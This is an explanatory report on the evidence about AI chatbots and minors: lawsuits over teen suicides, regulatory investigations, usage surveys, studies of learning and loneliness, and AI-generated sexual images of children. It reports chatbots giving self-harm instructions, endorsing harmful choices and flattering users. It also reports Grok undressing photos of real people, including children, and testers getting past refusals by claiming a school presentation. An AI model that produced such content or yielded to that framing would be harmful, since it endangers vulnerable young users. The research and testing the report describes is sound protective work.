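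Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. She left room to reconsider, and *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025) accordingly described the ruling as a rejection "at least for now". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis cursory and noted that a company can't automatically appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement then removed the chance of an appeal after trial. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope.

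These precedents only partly fit chatbots. Unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot's reply is written for one person, who may have just described a plan to die. That makes the exchange more like a private conversation. In 2017, a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of manslaughter for pressuring her boyfriend to kill himself, largely by phone and text message. Her case differs from the chatbot cases because she intended the death, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can have intentions.

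OpenAI has another defense under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. This defense looks weaker because OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

### What must a family prove about cause?

A family must convince a jury that the defect or negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and defendants can argue that the person's own act relieves the company of liability. Plaintiffs respond that the company could foresee the act, which is why the 377 flagged messages are so important to the Raines' case.

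Statistics alone would seldom settle an individual case. Suppose researchers found that a certain chatbot raised the suicide rate among similar teenagers from 10 to 15 per 100,000. Five of every 15 deaths would then not have happened without it, so with no other information, the chance that it made the difference in a particular death is one in three:

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 = 0.33

This chance would reach one half only if the rate doubled. A transcript can greatly raise or lower the chance. It might show, for example, that a teenager was about to confide in a parent and that the chatbot advised against it.

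State governments can avoid much of this difficulty by suing under consumer protection law, which generally requires them to prove that a company misled the public, but not that its product caused anyone's death.

### Congress and the Meta rules

Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025, along with Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and another parent. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The hearing brought the cases to a national audience but added few new ones. The same deaths appear in lawsuits, testimony, news reports and state complaints, so counting each appearance separately would overstate the number of deaths.

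Evidence has also come from a company's own files. In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could acceptably write. It permitted the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, though it barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

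Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after questions from Reuters. The document shows that the risk came from a written policy as well as from unpredictable software. It doesn't show how often such conversations took place or whether they hurt anyone. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month.

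### Federal and state investigations

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to minors, make money from engagement, and enforce age limits. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders are not evidence of wrongdoing, because the FTC issued them under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

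The agency's 2026 inquiry could lead to enforcement. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy in general, not only those involving minors.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, as Florida's had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of promising safety, particularly to parents, when its products were harmful. They also object to its collection of children's data and to its listing of the app as suitable for ages 12 and 13. The eight complaints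 share lawyers and long passages of text, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

Kentucky has sued Character Technologies. In a less redacted version of the complaint that became public in October 2026, the state's attorney general alleges that the company's chatbots urged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), who reported this in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior. But the company had added safeguards by then, so his test is weak evidence about the earlier version.

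Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and is looking for a buyer. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and the private conversations the company holds. The company had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the states' notice as described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, but no court has ruled on them.

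The states are also concerned that a buyer could remove the company's limits on minors, because those limits are voluntary. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against a company, and families who have not been paid may have to compete with its other creditors. Lawsuits are therefore a less dependable remedy against a startup than against a company the size of Google.

### Why the number of cases needs a comparison

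If the allegations in Raine are correct, engineers know they need to make the system trigger a response when it detects a crisis. But one case cannot show how often systems fail to do this or whether the teenager would have died anyway.

A count of cases cannot show whether chatbots affect the risk of suicide unless it is compared with the number of young users and the rate at which teenagers die by suicide anyway. In 2021, 1,952 Americans aged 14 to 18 died by suicide, or 9.0 per 100,000, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Suppose five million people of this age regularly use a chatbot, which is probably too low judging by surveys. The table shows how many of them would die by suicide in a year under different assumptions about the chatbot's effect.

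| Chatbot's effect on users' risk | Deaths among five million users | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 10% | 405 | 45 fewer |
| None | 450 | none |
| Raises it by 10% | 495 | 45 more |

In all three rows, hundreds of teenagers who used the chatbot die, and some of them will have told it about their distress. A few lawsuits a year would be consistent with any of the rows. Because families sue only over deaths that a chatbot may have caused, we can't tell from lawsuits whether it also prevented deaths, even if it prevented many.

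The calculation is only a starting point, because teenagers who confide in chatbots may be more troubled than others, in which case more than 450 would die even if the chatbot had no effect. Lawsuits also exclude families who never saw the chat logs or didn't want to sue. And even if the average effect were zero, a chatbot could help many teenagers and endanger a few, which would still be a reason to fix it.

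OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. If the same share applies there, about 100,000 people of all ages have such conversations each week, and safeguards that worked for 99 percent of them would still fail about 1,000. Companies and regulators could learn more by measuring how often safeguards fail, and by comparing what happens to similar users under different safeguards, than by waiting for more lawsuits.

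## What surveys, chatbot tests and experiments show about minors

Most American teenagers use AI chatbots, mainly for information, schoolwork and fun. A smaller group also talks to them about feelings and personal problems. Researchers know much more about how many minors do this than about how it affects them.

### How many minors use chatbots

*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, has the newest national figures. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The institute surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and found that 77 percent of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47 percent did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but 36 percent of 9-year-olds and 55 percent of 11-year-olds had used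 one.

Few of the young people were enthusiastic about AI. Of the teenagers who used it, 11 percent said they enjoyed it "a lot". Four percent of all the young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, while 32 percent of the teenagers named YouTube.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports an earlier survey, from March 2026, of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17. In it, 71 percent of those aged 13 to 15 and 77 percent of those aged 16 and 17 had used a chatbot. The report's headline figure, that 86 percent of children use AI, also counts the AI summaries that search engines display without anyone asking for them.

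Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent used chatbots. More than half had used them to search for information or get help with schoolwork, and 47 percent for fun. Pew also found that 28 percent used chatbots at least daily and 4 percent almost constantly (Gallagher, 2025, *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills*). ChatGPT was the most popular, at 59 percent, followed by Gemini at 23 percent. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would therefore miss the products that most teenagers use.

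### Why estimates of companionship range from 12 to 72 percent

The most widely quoted figure, that 72 percent of teenagers have used AI companions, comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), and the definition also covered ChatGPT and Claude. A teenager who had only asked ChatGPT about algebra might reasonably have answered yes. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Education Week that some respondents may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Only about a third of the teenagers had used companions for social interaction and relationships, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

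Researchers get lower figures when they ask about a specific activity. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

| Survey | What respondents had done | Ages | Share |
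|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | Used an "AI companion", broadly defined | 13–17 | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 9–17 | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of everyone |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 12–21 | 19% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | Had casual conversations with a chatbot | 13–17 | 16% |
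| McClain and colleagues, same survey | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 13–17 | 12% |

The 19 percent figure includes young adults, who ask for such advice more often. Among respondents under 18, about 16 percent (106 of 677) had done so, which is close to Pew's result. In an earlier survey, the share for the whole age range was 13 percent. McBain and colleagues date that survey to 2024, but *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that it ran in February and March 2025. Use may therefore have grown by almost half in about nine months, although the wording of the question differed slightly between the two surveys.

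In a widely reported survey of 1,000 high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 19 percent said they "or a friend" had had a romantic relationship with AI, according to Futurism. Including friends makes the figure much larger than the share of students who have had such a relationship themselves. For example, if 3.5 percent of students had had one and each respondent also knew whether five friends had, about 19 percent would answer yes (1 − 0.965^6).

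### What happened when researchers posed as minors

Surveys can't show what chatbots write to minors in a crisis, so researchers have posed as teenagers and scored the replies. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, set up ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. It also put 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, 20 times each. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* reports that more than half of the 1,200 answers contained harmful content. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of such tests, reports that the share was 44 percent for the fictional teenager struggling with self-harm, and that the answers included a step-by-step suicide plan.

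The researchers designed the prompts to provoke bad answers, so the result does not mean that half of teenagers' conversations go wrong. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers sometimes got an answer by saying that the information was for a presentation, which a determined teenager could also do.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested whether 10 therapy and companion bots would endorse harmful proposals from three fictional teenagers in distress, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. The bots endorsed the proposals in 19 of 60 cases (32 percent), and no bot opposed every proposal.

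The type of chatbot makes a large difference. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in October 2025, tested 25 popular chatbots by simulating adolescents in three emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations (83 percent), and companion chatbots in 10 of 45 (22 percent). This supports treating companion apps as riskier than general assistants, even though fewer minors use them.

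Retests of newer models have produced mixed results. The review found that newer versions handle explicit statements such as "I want to end it" much better than older ones, and that most chatbots offer crisis resources. They still have trouble with the hints and gradual disclosures more typical of teenagers. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, with the same 120 prompts. It rated 43 percent of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, compared with 53 percent of GPT-5's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of the safeguards in the ChatGPT app. Companies change their models often, and all these percentages describe products that have since been updated or replaced.

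Researchers now use AI to simulate children, which allows much larger tests. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. In half of them, the chatbot received added instructions saying that the user was 13 to 17 and that it should avoid romantic roleplay, discourage emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people. The scenarios and the simulated teenager were the same in both halves, so a consistent difference between them would show the instructions' effect. A company could use this method to test a safeguard before releasing it.

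Simulated children may not write like real ones. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulates children aged 7 to 11 in five-turn conversations. Three people rated 100 of the simulated questions and found 70 percent clearly childlike, 26 percent slightly off and 4 percent not childlike at all. Five turns is also short compared with the months of conversation described in some of the lawsuits. Tests with fictional children also can't show how a reply would affect a real child.

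### What companies report about distress

Only the companies can see how often users are in distress in real conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on an analysis of use in a typical week and definitions it developed with clinicians. It also estimated that 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company gave no separate figures for minors.

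OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change such numbers a lot, because the conversations are rare. If 1,000 of a million users were suicidal, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The company would report a rate of 0.19 percent when the true rate was 0.10 percent.

OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. This is evidence of progress, but OpenAI wrote the rules and chose the conversations. Regulators would learn more if outsiders made the same measurements and reported results for minors separately.

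Anthropic found in 2025 that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because one user can have dozens of conversations. It is also weak evidence about minors, since Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

### Experiments on learning

The strongest causal evidence about minors concerns schoolwork. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, and students practiced problems and then took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three practice conditions.

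| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | – | – |
| Unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version, also based on GPT-4 | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the unrestricted chatbot often asked for the answer, so they got less practice at solving problems. They did not realize they had learned less. The tutoring version had instructions to give hints rather than answers, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. It prevented nearly all the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than classmates who had used only their books.

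GPT-4, now an old model, got only about half of these problems right on its own. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, which should help students who read the explanations but also makes copying more rewarding. The experiment covers one school and exams taken right after practice, so it doesn't show what happens over a school year.

The evidence suggests that how students use AI matters more than whether they use it. *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), a national survey by Common Sense Media, found that 70 percent of teenagers used AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two thirds of those handed some of the thinking over to it. The survey did not measure what they learned. In Pew's survey, one teenager in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

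Other experiments have found that AI can improve learning when teachers guide its use. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary students worked on English with a GPT-4-based chatbot under teachers' supervision. Randomly chosen participants scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than students outside the program. An average student who gained that much would overtake about 12 percent of their classmates. But the participants also got extra hours of teaching, so the gain may not be due entirely to AI.

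*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) gave AI suggestions to a random group of human tutors in the United States. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic than students whose tutors worked without AI. Students of lower-rated tutors gained the most. The child never talks to the chatbot, which avoids both copying and the risk of a harmful conversation.

In Pew's survey, about a quarter of all teenagers called chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, another quarter called them somewhat helpful, and only 3 percent found them of little or no help. These answers may be unreliable, since the Turkish students misjudged their own learning.

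### Chatbots as a place to ask for help

Some teenagers talk to a chatbot because they can't get help elsewhere. About four in ten teenagers who had a major episode of depression in the past year received no mental health care, according to research cited by McBain and colleagues. A chatbot is free or cheap, answers at any hour and doesn't report to a parent. Researchers writing in a Lancet journal think a chatbot's immediate, nonjudgmental advice could benefit emotional development if it has safeguards, according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

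Of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked chatbots for mental health advice, 25 percent called it very helpful and 67 percent somewhat helpful. But people can be satisfied with bad advice, and chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them. In a separate survey of adolescents, Myers and colleagues found that 65 percent believed AI had helped them or a friend, while 9 percent reported harmful experiences with chatbots.

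The benefits of using AI for mental health support may not last. In the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, young people who turned to AI during mental health struggles reported more obstacles to professional care than others did, such as cost, a lack of support from parents or not knowing that help existed. Many felt better right after using AI, but this did not reliably lead to good experiences over time. The findings come from a small group. According to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, 12 percent of a sample of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, or about 160, had used AI mainly for mental health support.

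For some young people, chatbots add to professional care instead of replacing it. In McBain and colleagues' survey, people who had recently talked with a doctor about their mental health were more likely to ask a chatbot about it too. But about seven in ten of those who asked a chatbot had not seen a doctor about their mental health in the past six months. Some may not have needed to, since the survey question also covered ordinary stress. A chatbot could do the others a lot of good by encouraging them to seek care, or harm them by making care seem unnecessary.

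Secrecy makes harm harder to notice. Of the young people who had asked for mental health advice, 63 percent had told nobody. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 17 percent of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt "wasn't OK" or was not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. But privacy is part of a chatbot's appeal to teenagers who are afraid to talk to anyone, so automatic alerts to parents could drive away some who most need help.

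### Do chatbots make teenagers lonely?

In the same survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. But this may be *reverse causation*, meaning that loneliness makes children more likely to turn to AI.

Reverse causation alone could explain a gap this large. Suppose 440 of 1,000 children are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI. If 30 percent of the lonely children and 20 percent of the others use AI every day, 132 daily users are lonely and 112 are not. That means 54 percent of daily users are lonely (132 ÷ 244), compared with 41 percent of the other children (308 ÷ 756). The survey's figures give almost the same percentages, even though AI causes no loneliness in this example.

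Larger surveys can measure the correlation between AI use and distress more precisely, but they don't show its cause. Among more than 5,500 students surveyed by The Jed Foundation, those who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data can't show whether AI use contributed to this or whether students already in distress turned to AI. The students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, so they don't represent the country either. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that about 21 percent of 39,761 Ontario students had asked a chatbot for emotional support or relationship advice, and that they too were more likely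 to have serious emotional problems.

Surveys that follow the same people over time can help separate cause from effect, because they show which came first. Researchers in China surveyed more than 3,800 adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but that dependence did not predict later mental health problems. This supports the view that mental health problems lead to AI dependence rather than the reverse. However, the surveys predate most of today's chatbots and covered AI in general. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest both that troubled children seek out AI and that AI may make their troubles worse.

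The evidence on dependence is weaker still. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 42 percent of children who used AI daily said it would be hard to go without it for a month. That could reflect either usefulness or compulsion, and many people would say the same about a search engine. More worryingly, a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

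A chatbot's manner affects how close adolescents feel to it. In an online experiment, 284 people aged 11 to 15 read two versions of a chatbot's response to an everyday social problem. One was warm and personal, and the other made clear that it came from a machine. The adolescents found the warm version more trustworthy and felt closer to it, and those who preferred it tended to have weaker relationships with family and friends. But they considered both versions about equally helpful, which suggests that a company could make a chatbot less personal without making its advice seem worse. The adolescents only read transcripts, though, and the results may not apply to those who talk to a chatbot for months.

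### Trials with adults

Researchers have run longer experiments with adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

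Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. This is another correlation, because participants chose how long to use it, though news stories often present it as an effect of the chatbot. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is worse than having none.

Shorter experiments have found a benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reported that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching online videos. These conversations could still cause harm over a year if they gradually replace friends.

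The longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness when researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Because the result depends on the measure, the study is weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, even in adults.

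The effects could be larger or smaller on children than on adults. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends and settle arguments, so hours with an AI companion that never gets annoyed could take away practice that adults no longer need. But most teenagers see classmates every day whether they want to or not, which may protect them from the isolation that a lonely adult can fall into. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial also used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, while the minors in Common Sense Media's October 2026 report spent about an hour with AI on days when they used it.

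### Which harms have causal evidence

Of the harms that parents and politicians worry about, only the loss of learning has solid causal evidence in minors, and that evidence concerns unrestricted chatbot help during practice. Tests show that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to users who appear to be minors. The evidence on loneliness, dependence, depression and suicide in minors consists of correlations and case reports, which do not show whether chatbots on average worsen, ease or have no effect on these problems.

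Researchers could get better evidence without giving children a product that might hurt them. They could pay a random half of teenage users to stop using chatbots for a month. Companies could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of their young users first and compare the two groups. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect in November 2025, so researchers could also compare users just under 18, who lost access, with those just over 18, who kept it. Hyman and colleagues used the age limit of 50 in much the same way to study wage insurance.

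Most of these studies depend on data that the companies hold. Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) summarizes an argument by three Cornell researchers for laws that give independent researchers access to that data. The Cornell researchers worry that a child may gradually stop turning to friends and family even though nothing the chatbot writes is objectionable. Tests that score one conversation at a time would miss this harm.

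## AI-generated sexual images of minors

A fabricated sexual image of a child would not exist without the software that made it, so researchers don't have to establish whether AI caused the harm, as they do with loneliness. But they struggle to determine how many children are affected, because the best-known counts mix new images with old ones and false alarms.

"Nudify" apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. When the victim is a child, the user is often a classmate, according to *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that collects US reports of child sexual exploitation. Offenders also use AI to generate abuse material that shows no actual child, and to alter existing pictures of real abuse victims, which victimizes them again. Some use fakes for blackmail, and NCMEC has seen cases in which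 an offender made a fake nude after a child refused to send a real one. Even a fully synthetic image does harm if investigators spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

### What teenagers and schools report

Thorn, a nonprofit that develops software for detecting abuse material, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 6 percent said someone had made a fake nude of them, and about 13 percent knew someone who had been a target. The Center for Democracy and Technology found in *In Deep Trouble* (2024) that 15 percent of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake depicting someone connected with their school.

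The 6 percent figure comes closest to measuring how many young people are victims, but it rests on about 70 respondents, so a few mistaken or joking answers would change it noticeably. The other two figures are higher partly because many students can know about the same case. Both surveys date from 2024, before image generators became as good and easy to use as they are now.

One or two students can harm many of their classmates. In December 2024, prosecutors in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, charged two boys with making several hundred fake images of about 60 girls, most of them from the boys' private school. The school had received a tip about a year earlier but had not told the police. Other cases may never come to light, because schools have reason to keep quiet and victims may not learn that an image exists.

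British children can report sexual images of themselves to a helpline called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of suspected fakes, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The increase could partly reflect better awareness of the helpline.

### What 1.5 million reports contain

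US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's breakdown shows that most of the 2025 reports did not concern new images.

| What companies reported in 2025 | Reports | New AI-generated image? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million | No |
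| Abuse material in other training data | Over 12,000 | No |
| Users altering or otherwise engaging with an abuse file, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 | In some cases |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 | If the attempt succeeded |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chats | Over 3,000 | Usually not |
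| Some link to AI, but too little information | Over 133,000 | Unknown |

Training data, the pictures and text that a company collects to build a model, account for about three quarters of the reports, and nearly all of those reports were false alarms. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, that it had scanned public web data and automatically reported 1,098,047 possible matches. Human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 as abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6 percent.

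Without Amazon's reports, the categories add up to about 330,000, which is five times the 2024 total instead of 22 times. Part of that increase comes from companies looking harder. Just over 7,000 reports certainly involve AI-generated abuse material, and some of the 133,000 unclear reports may too.

NCMEC also gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. About four fifths of these are cases where a user gave an AI tool an abuse file without written instructions. These cases are serious because the user evidently had the file, but they don't establish that the tool produced anything new.

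For months, the public misread the number of AI-related reports to NCMEC. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, traced the problem to a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. In her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she explained that companies tick it for new AI images, for old images in training data and for written requests that a chatbot refused. News stories and a Senate press release treated the total for early 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images, although at least 78 percent of it came from Amazon's scans. NCMEC replied that it was working on a more detailed form, but that any form depends on what companies choose to enter.

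The data also miss many AI-generated images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had flagged just over 11,000. Staff don't examine every file, and they can overlook a convincing fake. By the end of 2025, they had also identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

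### Which companies report

After Amazon, the AI companies that report most include xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and OpenAI. xAI filed over 135,000 reports in 2025, but police initially could not use more than 90 percent of them because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). xAI later resubmitted them with more detail. It had filed another 127,000 by June 2026, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. OpenAI filed about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or one piece of content, so the number of reports doesn't equal the number of offenders or images.

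A high number of reports from a company can mean that its product attracts abusers or that the company is good at catching them. A low number is no more informative, because some companies may not report the abuse on their products. The operator of a nudify app, for example, has little reason to report its own customers. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed a report in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The totals are also global, and only 9 percent of all CyberTipline reports that year, whether or not they involved AI, came from the United States.

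### Three growth rates for the same year

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assess suspected abuse material and get it removed. The IWF's figures for AI-generated material rose in 2025 by 14 percent, 154 percent or 260-fold, depending on the measure.

The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Reports containing such material rose 154 percent, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), but one report can contain a single picture or thousands. The largest increase, in IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026), is for videos alone, which rose from 13 to more than 3,400. These numbers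 imply that the IWF found about a third fewer still images in 2025 than in 2024.

All three are correct, and the rise in videos is evidence that offenders adopted video generators as soon as these became good enough. None of them measures how much material exists, because the IWF counts only what people report or its analysts find. The analysts also recognize AI images partly by their visible mistakes, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). They will miss more of these images as generators make fewer mistakes.

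### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photos of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Some of the photos showed children. Grok posted the results publicly, and Musk drew more attention to the trend by having Grok put him in a bikini, according to *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026). Musk later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences".

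The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear, so many of these images would not be illegal, and the estimates aren't comparable with figures from NCMEC or the IWF.

Regulators acted within weeks. In January, California's attorney general opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI restricted the editing of photos of real people that month. Police have since arrested several users, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. People depicted in the images are suing xAI, and xAI has sued a user for allegedly evading its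 safeguards.

The episode suggests that the problem extends beyond obscure apps, since a well-known company offered the capability to a mass audience. The company was able to restrict it within days once it decided to.

### What federal law covers

Federal child pornography law already applies to many AI images. It covers computer-generated images that people can't distinguish from images of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and images altered to make an identifiable minor appear to be engaged in such conduct. A separate law bans obscene images of minors even if no real child is involved.

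Two gaps remain. Some nudified pictures may fall outside the first law, because nudity alone doesn't always count as "sexually explicit conduct". The Constitution may also protect possessing wholly synthetic images at home. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images, partly because no child was involved in making them. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

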